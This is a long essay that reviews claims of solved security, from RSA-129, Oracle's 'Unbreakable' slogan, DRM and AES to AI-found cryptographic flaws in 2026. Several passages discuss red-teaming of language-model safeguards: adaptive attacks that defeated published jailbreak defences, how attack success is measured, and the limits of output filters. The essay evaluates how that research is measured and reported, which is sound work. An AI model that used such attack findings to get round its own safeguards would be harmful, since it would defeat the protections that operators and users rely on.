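# Claims That a Security Problem Was Solved: The Record from Unbreakable Ciphers to AI Jailbreak Safeguards

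## What a claim of solved security says and how to score it

Since the 1970s, companies and researchers have repeatedly announced that they had solved a security problem. They have said that nobody could read a certain cipher, copy a certain disc, write a program that passes a certain test for bots, or talk a certain chatbot into helping with a weapon. A few of these claims have stood for decades, while others were proved wrong within days. To compare them fairly, we need to know exactly what each speaker claimed and what evidence could have shown the claim to be false.

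### One working attack is enough

*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the usual meaning of "secure" as an attacker being unable to read or write what they should not, or disturb the service of others. Each part is a claim that something will never happen, whoever the attacker is and whatever they try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this a "negative goal" because the defender must show that no attack works, and a single working attack is enough to defeat the claim.

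Ordinary testing is a poor way to check a goal of this sort. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, and attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Long use without complaints is not much better evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has looked. Google shipped a picture-cropping tool called Markup with Android 9 in 2018. Böhme recounts that security researchers did not discover until 2023 that the cropped-off part of the image was still in the file.

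In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2016) defines something as safe, such as a password, if it will protect its owner from harm. One theft shows that a password is unsafe, but no observation can show that it is safe, because that depends on the future. One stolen account can therefore refute a claim that some measure is sufficient ("any password of forty random characters is safe"). Nobody can refute a claim that a measure is necessary ("any password without a digit is unsafe"), because they would have to show that some password without a digit is safe. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that such passwords are safe nor refutes the advice against them.

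The softer claim that a measure "improves security" has the same problem. If people who follow the advice suffer as much fraud as people who ignore it, the adviser can reply that the measure is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that did not sink. The adviser can also say that attackers happened to find an easier way in, or that the attack is so rare, say one user in a million each year, that a difference would show only in a study of millions of people over several years. Any of these replies may be correct, so the comparison can't show whether the measure works. Herley proposes naming in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference.

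Oddly, a blunt boast in an advertisement is logically better than a careful one, because it can be proved wrong. A successful attack would disprove "unbreakable," but "adds a further layer of protection" is compatible with any outcome. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare vague claims to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every unsweetened bowl seems to confirm it, and any Scotsman who does add sugar can be dismissed as not a true one.

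A mathematical proof can only partly settle a claim of security, because it covers a mathematical model, and only observation can show whether a real machine matches that model. Herley and van Oorschot describe the value of a proof modestly, saying that it concentrates doubt on the assumptions. If the security of a key exchange depends on the difficulty of one well-studied computation and on correct programming, critics know to examine those two things.

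A proof can also show that a claim of security is false. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter on the outputs of a language model that can produce any string of text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule about what a program will do when run. For a rule of the second kind, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The theorem doesn't measure how often a filter errs in practice, and a filter may still be accurate enough to be worth having. But readers can reject, without testing the filter, any claim that it avoids both kinds of error for every rule.

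### Assume the enemy has the design

Whether an attack counts depends partly on what the attacker may know. The standard answer dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six requirements for army ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the apparatus (tables, code dictionaries, machines), not of the key. His reason was that an army has to give its apparatus to many people and may lose a copy to the enemy in any engagement.

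The third requirement, that correspondents be able to change the key at will, matters as much. Gantmann and Akhawe complain in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that everyone quotes the rule about secrecy and forgets this one. The two rules work together because correspondents can respond to a leaked key by changing it, but they have to replace the whole system if its safety depends on a hidden design and that design leaks.

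Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning. A defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and may keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each query meet these conditions, but a fixed random adjustment to every answer does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected answers from the observed ones.

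### Ten picks and a locksmith

Suppose a hotel fits a new lock to twenty rooms. The lock maker's tester tries ten picks that burglars already use, and none of them opens it. This is a static test, which uses a fixed list of known attacks. The result is true, and it is useful if the hotel is worried only about burglars who learned to pick other locks.

Then a locksmith buys one of the locks, takes it apart, and files a tool to suit its springs. The locksmith gets five tries at each door and opens 18 of the 20. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility", and the two sorts of test can give very different results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* to get past 12 published defences for language models, most of them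 more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

An attack success rate can measure the share of attempts that work or the share of targets eventually breached. The locksmith succeeded in 18 of 60 attempts, or 30%, but opened 90% of the doors. A guest cares about the second figure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that published rates in AI testing also usually measure the share of harmful requests that an attacker eventually got through, though papers frequently leave the definition ambiguous.

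Any such figure depends on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what counts as success. The hotel's attacker wants to enter a room, owns an identical lock to study, carries hand tools and has five tries. A man with a fire axe can also get in, but he doesn't refute a maker who claimed only that the lock resists picking. Carlini and colleagues likewise hold that a result outside the stated threat model can be valuable research but is not a break. This rule protects only people who stated a threat model, so the man with the axe does refute a maker who advertised that "nobody can open this door".

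### Four kinds of claim

Announcements about security differ in how much they commit the speaker to. The lock's maker could choose among four.

| Kind of claim | The maker's wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Nobody can pick this lock." | One picked lock |
| Comparative | "Harder to pick than any lock before it." | An older lock that does as well against the same locksmith, tools and number of tries |
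| Cost or time | "It will take an expert a week." | An expert who needs a day |
| Report of search | "Our locksmiths tried for a month and found nothing." | Evidence that the search did not happen as described |

Nineteenth-century generals made absolute claims about security, and Oracle later advertised its database software as "Unbreakable". Kerckhoffs quotes a General Lewal, who declared that a certain class of ciphers was unreadable, or at least that nobody could decipher them without extraordinary difficulty. The qualification reduced an absolute claim to one about difficulty. In January 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, warned that no foolproof protection existed for AI and that users should be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. Its computer scientist Apostol Vassilev said of the unsolved theoretical problems, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." At the time,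 NIST said that no method existed "as yet", but an article by Vassilev that it lists under May 2026 goes further and sets out information-theoretic limits on how robust AI security can be.

Comparative claims sound modest but are easy to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a language model and 31% for a rival attack. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. A request that gets through 1% of the time on a single try gets through at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures measured different things. Grading errors can also distort comparisons. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly give way half the time, but a grader that is 80% accurate on each reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

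Counting only the requests a filter blocks is also unhelpful, because a request that gets through may still produce nothing harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how small scoring choices can change the result. The AI grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting those refusals as successes for the defence would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

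Anyone who estimates the cost or time needed to break a system should state whether the figure covers only the first break or all later ones too. Some officers of Kerckhoffs's day held that a field cipher need resist for only three or four hours, because orders in battle soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs disagreed for two reasons. A message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer. And once the enemy has worked out the key from one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key.

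A report of search is the hardest of the four to judge, because a later break does not make it false. The maker's locksmiths still tried for a month and found nothing. The break disproves only what most readers inferred from the report. Such a report is more useful if it names what the searchers tried. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested AI models against widely accessible jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the better systems as resisting the families of jailbreaks that the testers tried, which leaves open how they would fare against others.

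The wording of a claim is separate from its backing. Amer and colleagues want anyone who offers an assurance to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectation. Advertisements often make absolute claims backed only by expectation.

### Four outcomes, and what to write down

A claim *held* if competent people attacked it adaptively, within its threat model, and nobody had published a break by December 2026. The verdict includes a date because, as Herley points out, a system with no known flaw may be secure or may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

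A claim *held only in a narrower form* if the original wording failed but a more limited version survives. One example is the seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system. Its developers proved that it keeps information from leaking between programs, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, as Böhme describes, an attack called Spectre broke that guarantee by inferring secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing. The proof is still valid for its model, which leaves out timing. A report of search also belongs here if outsiders later found something its testers missed, because the report is still true of those testers and the hours they spent.

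A claim is *broken* if somebody, working within the claim's threat model, carried out an attack that the speaker had said was impossible or would take far more resources than it did.

The remaining outcome is *never properly tested*, which applies when nobody independent had the access, or perhaps the motive, to make a serious attempt at breaking the system. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that this describes much of what AI developers publish about safety. It lists typical claims and what outsiders would need to check them. When developers report that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts", they tend to withhold the prompts. When they report that a model gives no dangerous help above some threshold, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. The paper is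 arguing for a conference rule and uses these claims as illustrations, so it does not measure how common the practice is. Still, a reader can check whether any given document includes the prompts and protocols.

Six facts make it possible to compare cases. The first is the exact wording of the claim, because a paraphrase can turn "we found no way in" into "there is no way in". The second is who made the claim, since an advertising department and a design team may describe the same product differently. The third is the date of the claim. The fourth is time to break, measured from the release of the product or claim to the first public break. The fifth is the money, hours and skill the break required, because a flaw that took a laboratory a year differs from one that took a teenager a weekend. The sixth is whether the owner could repair the damage. A new key or a software update may fix the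 problem in a day, but the damage may be irreparable if the secret is built into millions of players or cards already in customers' homes.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody has counted all the claims of solved security, so no one can work out what share of them failed. A list of famous failures will overstate that share. Herley and van Oorschot observe that showing a system to be insecure is interesting mainly if people had believed it secure. Researchers therefore go after trusted targets and publish when they succeed. Nasr and colleagues chose which 12 defences to attack, so their result is strong evidence about how those defences had been tested but weak evidence about the odds that another defence would fail. Journalists have nothing to report when a product works for twenty years.

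An attacker who profits from a break has reason to keep it secret, so the first break may happen long before the first public one. Kerckhoffs tells of Henri IV of France, whose men intercepted coded letters from the Catholic League to the Spanish government. The mathematician François Viète found the key, and the king followed his enemies' intrigues for almost two years. Anyone scoring the League's cipher from public evidence during that time would have found no break.

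## Ciphers, databases and wallets advertised as unbreakable, 1977 to 2026

### A message that would never be read

The title of Martin Gardner's August 1977 column in *Scientific American* said that a new cipher would take millions of years to break. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented the cipher, now called RSA after their initials. They gave Gardner's readers an encrypted message and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it.

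RSA gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. The public key contains a large number that the owner made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number, or recover the two primes from it, can compute the private key. The number in the challenge had 129 digits, so it was later called RSA-129.

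Rivest told Gardner that even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years to factor. He assumed the best method then known and an imaginary machine that could multiply two numbers that large every nanosecond. Shamir later recalled the inventors' confidence that "the message will never be recovered".

The RSA-129 challenge, published in 1977, lasted almost seventeen years, until 2 April 1994. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, takes its title from the decrypted message and describes how they solved the challenge. About 600 volunteers lent spare computing time on more than 1,600 machines, including a couple of fax machines, for just under 220 days.

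Their method, the quadratic sieve, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For example, if the target is 91, the squares of 10 and 3 are 100 and 9, which both leave a remainder of 9. So 91 divides 100 − 9, which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and this gives the factors 7 and 13. A 129-digit number is too large for anyone to find such a pair by luck, so the volunteers collected more than eight million partial results, which a parallel computer took 45 hours to combine into pairs of squares. The first three pairs gave only the number itself and one as factors, but the fourth gave the two primes.

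Rivest's estimate assumed a speed for the machine and a number of steps for the calculation. The speed was generous, and a machine that fast was still hard to imagine in 1994, but the number of steps proved far too high. He had allowed for about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications, while Atkins and colleagues calculated that a newer factoring method would need about 5 × 10¹⁵. His machine would then finish in two months, and with the quadratic sieve it might need less than a day. They could not reconstruct how Rivest had reached his figure, and he did not remember. The likeliest method would have given 4 quadrillion years, so he may have miscounted a zero, but a tenfold error is small compared with the improvement in methods.

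The estimate was out of date by 1978, when the three inventors published a much lower one based on a newer algorithm. They seem to have chosen primes that would resist a special attack known at the time. The primes also resisted a related attack that nobody had yet published, which Atkins and colleagues put down to coincidence.

The claim about this message proved wrong, but RSA remained in use because its users could choose longer numbers. Atkins and colleagues warned that an organisation with a few million dollars could, in a few months, factor the 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) then in common use. They avoided a firmer prediction because the last one had been so wrong. Another team factored a number of that size in 1999. RSA-2048, a size now used in online finance, has 617 digits.

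### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

The RSA prize was informative because somebody won it. Companies more often point to a prize that nobody has won. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) explains in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, why an unclaimed prize is poor evidence of security.

Many organisers of cipher-cracking contests publish an encrypted file and keep the algorithm secret. A real attacker can often get the program and may already know part of the message. Academic cryptanalysts, however, seldom have the skills to reconstruct a secret design from a product, and Schneier says he finds the work boring. FEAL's designers ran a contest of this sort for their cipher in the mid-1980s. Nobody won it, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods.

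It is also hard to know how much work went into trying to win an unclaimed prize. Ten contestants who spend 100 hours each may all try the same thing, and some may be incompetent. The money is usually too little to attract experts. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of one person's time, and that person may get nothing if somebody else finishes first.

Schneier made an exception for the RSA challenges, because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers and the contests merely drew attention to their work. His own team had published the full design of its cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of any kind. This avoided arbitrary rules, but an unclaimed prize would still not have shown that Twofish was secure. The music industry's public challenge of 2000 and the bounties AI labs now offer for jailbreaks need the same scrutiny of their rules and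 entrants.

Schneier argues that trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has been through. That analysis takes years, which is a problem for a company with a product to launch.

### The signs of snake oil

Cryptographers called bogus encryption products "snake oil", after the cure-alls that travelling salesmen once sold. *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (Curtin, 1998) lists signs of a bogus product for buyers who cannot judge a cipher themselves. These buyers cannot tell from the output, because all encryption programs produce gibberish, even when an expert could easily read it. Someone who buys a worthless cipher may never learn that others are reading the messages.

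The list's warning signs for buyers include secret algorithms, "revolutionary breakthroughs", invented terms that the vendor does not explain, and supposed reviews by unnamed experts. "Military grade" has no agreed meaning. A vendor who offers to recover lost keys without having kept copies is admitting that the encryption can be bypassed.

Secret designs are a bad sign partly because they rarely stay secret. Schneier listed six, three of them from mobile phones, that researchers broke within months of disclosure. Some had been widely used for years before that.

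The list also includes "unbreakable", although one cipher comes close to deserving the word. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, which sender and recipient use once and destroy. Anyone who intercepts the result learns nothing about the wording, because every possible message of that length has a key that would produce the same encrypted text. But the guarantee no longer holds if anyone reuses a key. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, read a series of KGB messages because the Soviet pads were faulty. Even a perfect pad does not prevent tampering. An attacker who lacks the key but knows that a payment order is for $100 can change the encrypted digits so that it decrypts as $900. Curtin therefore advised buyers to ask exactly what a vendor meant by "break".

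These signs are evidence about the seller and only indirectly about the product. Curtin acknowledged that reputable companies sometimes sell good products with foolish advertising. Buyers should ask questions if they see one sign and should probably look elsewhere if they see several.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

Oracle was one of the world's largest software companies, and its database had begun as a project for a US intelligence agency. In November 2001 its chief executive, Larry Ellison, said at the Comdex trade show that the new version, Oracle 9i, was unbreakable. *A Decade of Oracle Security* (Jericho, 2008), a hostile but detailed timeline, reproduces a report of the speech. Ellison meant both that the database would keep running if a server or a whole site failed and that hackers could not get in. People had warned him that the word would attract attacks. He said that attacks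 had increased and that all had failed.

Oracle's advertisements used the word in both senses: "Oracle9i. Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." Two days after Ellison's speech was reported, Mary Ann Davidson, who then managed security products at Oracle, told Congress that no security was bullet-proof, and that a vendor who constantly issued security patches had paid too little attention to security during design.

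In December the British researcher David Litchfield announced a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server, the program that connects a database to the web. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies input into a space too small to hold it and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully could take control. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* reported that Litchfield had found at least seven more flaws. Some let an attacker run commands on the machine remotely, and one of the more serious had been in every version of the database since at least Oracle 8.

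The first break became public about a month after the launch, but the claim had been false from the start. Oracle released 20 fixes on 6 February 2002, the day before Litchfield was due to speak about the flaws at a conference. In March the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of software flaws, issued advisory CA-2002-08 on vulnerabilities in Oracle's servers, including buffer overflows and insecure default settings.

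Oracle kept the slogan. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* reported that when Giga Information Group described three vulnerabilities, Oracle responded with free "Unbreakable Security eKits". Ellison said on television in February 2002 that nobody had hacked an Oracle database in ten years. That November he said that Oracle's website had faced as many as 30,000 attacks a week during the campaign and that none had succeeded. Like the entries in a badly run prize contest, those attacks are weak evidence of security. Nobody knows how many were competent or distinct, and they targeted Oracle's own site rather than customers' databases, which had varied settings. Litchfield, meanwhile, had shown what a skilled person could do by studying the product.

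Davidson, by then chief security officer, said that the slogan referred to fourteen independent security evaluations the database had passed and to Oracle's commitment to secure development, and was not a literal claim that the products were impregnable. Her defence replaced an absolute claim about the product with an account of what Oracle had done, which later flaws could not disprove.

She also argued that the slogan improved security. She told Salkever (2002), in *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*, that it gave staff something to live up to, because no group wanted to embarrass the company. She said that customers who bought Oracle's products because they were better than their rivals, even if imperfect, would push the whole industry to improve. She described a compulsory questionnaire on fifteen common mistakes, including buffer overflows. Schneier was critical, saying that "fixing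 buffer overflows is the price of admission," but Litchfield accepted her explanation at the time and praised Oracle's speed, since it had to test each fix on some sixty operating systems.

If Davidson's argument was right, Oracle should have become better at preventing and repairing flaws. The fixes in Jericho's timeline add up to 9 in 2000, 31 in 2001, 47 in 2002, 19 in 2003, 42 in 2004 and 239 in 2005. These totals look bad by the test Davidson had offered Congress. But they can't show whether Oracle improved, because they cover a growing range of products and a company that searches harder will also find and fix more flaws.

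The quality of the repairs is better evidence, and here the slogan did not seem to make Oracle more careful. In January 2005 Litchfield complained that some of Oracle's patches stopped only the example attacks he had sent. One example contained a space, so Oracle's patch rejected any request with a space in it. The patch, which had taken Oracle eight months, passed a static test against that example but failed if an attacker left out the space.

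Oracle did not become more welcoming to people who tested its products, either. In 2002 Davidson wrote that the company did not blame researchers for finding flaws. Three years later she accused some of them of handing weapons to hackers. Darrow (2015) reports in *Oracle's security conundrum* that in August 2015 she scolded customers on her blog for running their own security tests and noted that the tests might violate their licences. Oracle quickly removed the post and distanced itself from it. That October it released 154 fixes in one update, some for flaws that could let an attacker without a password run operations remotely.

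Other large software companies also had serious flaws, and The Register judged Oracle's no more numerous or severe. We can't know what would have happened without the slogan, so Davidson may be right that it did some good. But the record contains little evidence that it did, and customers who took the advertisement literally were misled.

### A wallet called "unhackable"

In 2018 a company called Bitfi sold an "unhackable" wallet, a small device for controlling cryptocurrency, which the antivirus pioneer John McAfee promoted. Bitfi offered a bounty to anyone who bought a wallet loaded with coins and got the coins out. The bounty tested whether a thief could take coins from a stolen wallet without being given the passphrase. It did not test whether someone could steal coins by tampering with the device before the owner used it.

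Researchers soon gained control of the wallet's software, and one of them made it run the video game *Doom*. This refuted the claim that the wallet was "unhackable" in the ordinary sense of the word, but it did not earn the bounty because they had not taken the coins. Saleem Rashid and Ryan Castellucci then showed that they could recover secret keys from a wallet's memory after its owner had used it. At the end of August, Bitfi dropped the word "unhackable" and closed the bounty.

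### AES and the value of a margin

The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, is the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. It came out of a public competition that NIST opened in 1997 to replace DES, an older standard whose keys were only 56 bits long. By 1998, groups with almost no funding had broken DES messages by trying keys one after another.

Designers entered fifteen ciphers, published every detail, and then tried to break one another's work. They were the people best able to do so, and success could build their reputations. NIST chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000 and adopted it as the standard in 2001.

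AES scrambles data by repeating the same steps in rounds. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how many their attacks can defeat. When Daemen and Rijmen submitted the design, they knew of attacks on versions with up to six rounds that were faster than trying every key. They added four more rounds as a security margin because they expected attacks to improve, whereas Rivest had based his estimate on factoring methods staying as they were.

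Attacks have improved only a little. In 2011 cryptographers found an attack on all ten rounds that is about four times faster than trying every key. It counts as a break by a strict academic standard, but it still needs around 2¹²⁶ trials, so it makes no practical difference. The other main type of attack works on seven of the ten rounds.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a version of the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The new version relies on earlier work that assumes the attacker can obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take more than a quadrillion years.

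That number is as open to doubt as Rivest's, because a better method could reduce it. Anthropic gives an example from another cipher, LEA, which has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. LEA's users are safe for now because the cipher has a margin of eleven more rounds. The claim about AES has held, and the cipher still has a margin of three rounds beyond the seven-round attack after a quarter of a century of published attempts.

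A cipher's strong reputation can discourage people from looking for weaknesses. In Anthropic's first runs, the model gave up on AES, reasoning that such a well-studied cipher had no easy flaws left to find. The researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to look for new ideas. The model then took about a week to find and refine the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run an attack that recovers real keys to check that it works, but a speed-up of an impractical attack needs expert review.

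Open review can also miss weaknesses, and it works best before people depend on a design. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, had survived two rounds of review over two years in a NIST competition when Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Neither design was a standard when its weakness was found.

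Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared choosing a well-studied cipher to a doctor choosing a tested antibiotic over an untried powder. The comparison fits AES well, though years of testing by people is weaker evidence of what a new kind of investigator might find.

### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic 2026).

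Researchers at each company had found the flaws independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography, so they have been there from the start, and fixing a programming error will not remove them. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

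The NSA's notice described "a significant threat", a phrase that also covered the dangers of quantum computing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the NSA, said the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the findings. Both descriptions could be accurate if the attacks work but are still expensive or hard to carry out. Outsiders cannot check this without the details.

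The secrecy left others to guess what was affected. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the research concerned other algorithms in current use. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred that the algorithms most likely to be affected were 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA with much shorter keys. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, and its price fell by about 15% in a day, although no public evidence shows that anyone can use the findings to steal coins. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were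 affected. That is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that RSA-2048 has failed.

AES is an unlikely candidate. The post-quantum standards officials want people to adopt replace methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, so they would not fix a broken AES.

Anthropic and OpenAI said that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Days earlier, Anthropic had published another result, about lattices, the mathematical structures underlying the main post-quantum standards. The companies said that the December findings were unrelated to it. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US government source called the lattice work theoretical and that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT did not expect it to threaten today's encryption. So the newer standards are unaffected by anything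 announced so far, but they have been under attack for fewer years than RSA.

Two companies and at least two governments know of serious weaknesses in the affected algorithms, but nobody has published a break, so outsiders would still have to count the algorithms as unbroken. The Catholic League's cipher was in the same position after Viète had found the key, but in this case the people who found the weaknesses have warned the algorithms' users.

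Replacing an algorithm takes much longer than changing a key. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating to new algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. American and British authorities had set a goal of early 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can switch algorithms rather than by their faith in any one algorithm. Switching will protect only new messages, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read once they are able to.

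## Copy protection for films, music and games, 1996 to 2026

### The customer is also the attacker

A cipher lets two people keep a message from everyone else. A studio that sells an encrypted film has a harder problem, because the buyer must be able to watch the film but might also copy it. The key has to be somewhere in the buyer's player or computer, which the buyer can take apart. The studio also cannot easily follow Kerckhoffs's advice and change a leaked key, because the old key will still open every disc already sold.

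Makers of PC software met this problem in the 1980s. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, recalls programs that would not run unless they detected a special plug attached to the computer or a deliberately damaged spot on the disk. Hobbyists ran these programs in a debugger, found the check and deleted it. They did this for sport and raced to post the first unprotected copy.

A weak scheme could still work on customers who did not want to break it. In 1981 Anderson worked for a firm whose stock-control program displayed a fault number every few months and asked the user to phone technical support. The number was an encrypted licence number, and paying customers got a password that kept the program running. Anyone who understood the trick could have defeated it, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and phoned support.

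Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues gave the general argument for expecting digital rights management (DRM) to fail in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant every means people use to share copies, from floppy disks passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that a few customers would always manage to get a mass-market film or song in a form they could copy, that people would copy things they wanted, and that fast connections linked them. DRM therefore has to stop every customer, because once one person makes an unprotected copy, everyone else can download it without any skill.

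Biddle and colleagues also described what they called "break once, break everywhere", in which a trick that opens one player opens every player of its type. Attackers can then spread the trick as well as the film. Giving each player different secrets limits the damage to the films that the compromised player can open, but unprotected copies of those films can still circulate.

Some copy protection can still be useful. Even a sophisticated system would achieve nothing if copies reached everyone instantly, but a weak one would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups. Real networks fall between these extremes, so a delay may be worth paying for. The argument is also based on experience rather than a proof. Attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by 2002, but a seller can't tell from that how long the next one will last.

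### DVDs and the music industry's challenge

The film industry adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs in 1996. Every licensed player contained secret keys, and its maker had to accept rules about copying. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs using secrets from an ordinary software player. Within weeks other programmers showed that CSS's 40-bit keys were easy to recover without a leak, so withdrawing the exposed key would not have helped.

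DeCSS spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 made it a crime to develop such tools. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that the break came very soon after people had the storage and bandwidth to share films. CSS may therefore have lasted three years because copied films were of little use before 1999, not because it was strong. Despite the break, DVDs succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry".

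The record companies' consortium with technology firms, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), planned instead to add watermarks to songs, faint distortions that players could detect but most listeners would not notice. *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* (Wallach, 2001) describes a design with two marks. A robust mark, which survived compression, identified the song as copyrighted, while a fragile mark disappeared if anyone compressed the file. A player that detected only the robust mark could refuse to play the song, because the missing fragile mark meant that someone had altered it. An attacker could defeat the scheme by removing the robust mark without spoiling the music.

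In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to break its protection methods, allowing about three weeks and offering up to $10,000. It gave contestants samples of marked music but no description of the methods, a fault Schneier had found in prize contests. Even so, a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by computer scientist Edward Felten, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI disputed this. The researchers wanted to publish, so they gave up any claim to the money because winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

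In April 2001 a recording-industry lawyer warned Felten that the team could face legal action under the DMCA if it published, and the researchers withdrew their paper from a conference. They then sued for the right to publish. The industry said it had never intended to take them to court, and the researchers presented the work that August. Wallach, who was a member of the team and therefore not a neutral source, wrote in October that attackers had defeated every watermarking scheme. By then SDMI had suspended its work without agreeing on a scheme.

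The dispute matters because if researchers risk a lawsuit by publishing a break, the absence of published breaks is weaker evidence that a system is secure.

### Discs designed to recover

The film industry assumed that some keys for its next discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, would leak. Their encryption system, AACS, let publishers blacklist a player whose keys had got out. According to an explanation quoted in *Entries Tagged "cracking"* (Schneier, 2007), the blacklist comes on the discs themselves, so new releases will not play on a compromised player even if its owner keeps it offline, though older discs will. Wallach had objected to such schemes in 2001 because the same player would also stop working for honest owners, and attackers could extract the keys of another player.

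The first HD DVD players went on sale in spring 2006. In late December a programmer known as muslix64 released a tool for decrypting the discs, and in January 2007 the same person broke the protection on Blu-ray. Schneier was cautious about the HD DVD report, which was still a rumour. Earlier in December he had announced that the protection on TiVo's video recorders had been broken, then had to correct himself because the program still needed each owner's own key. He was interested in whether the recovery feature in AACS would work.

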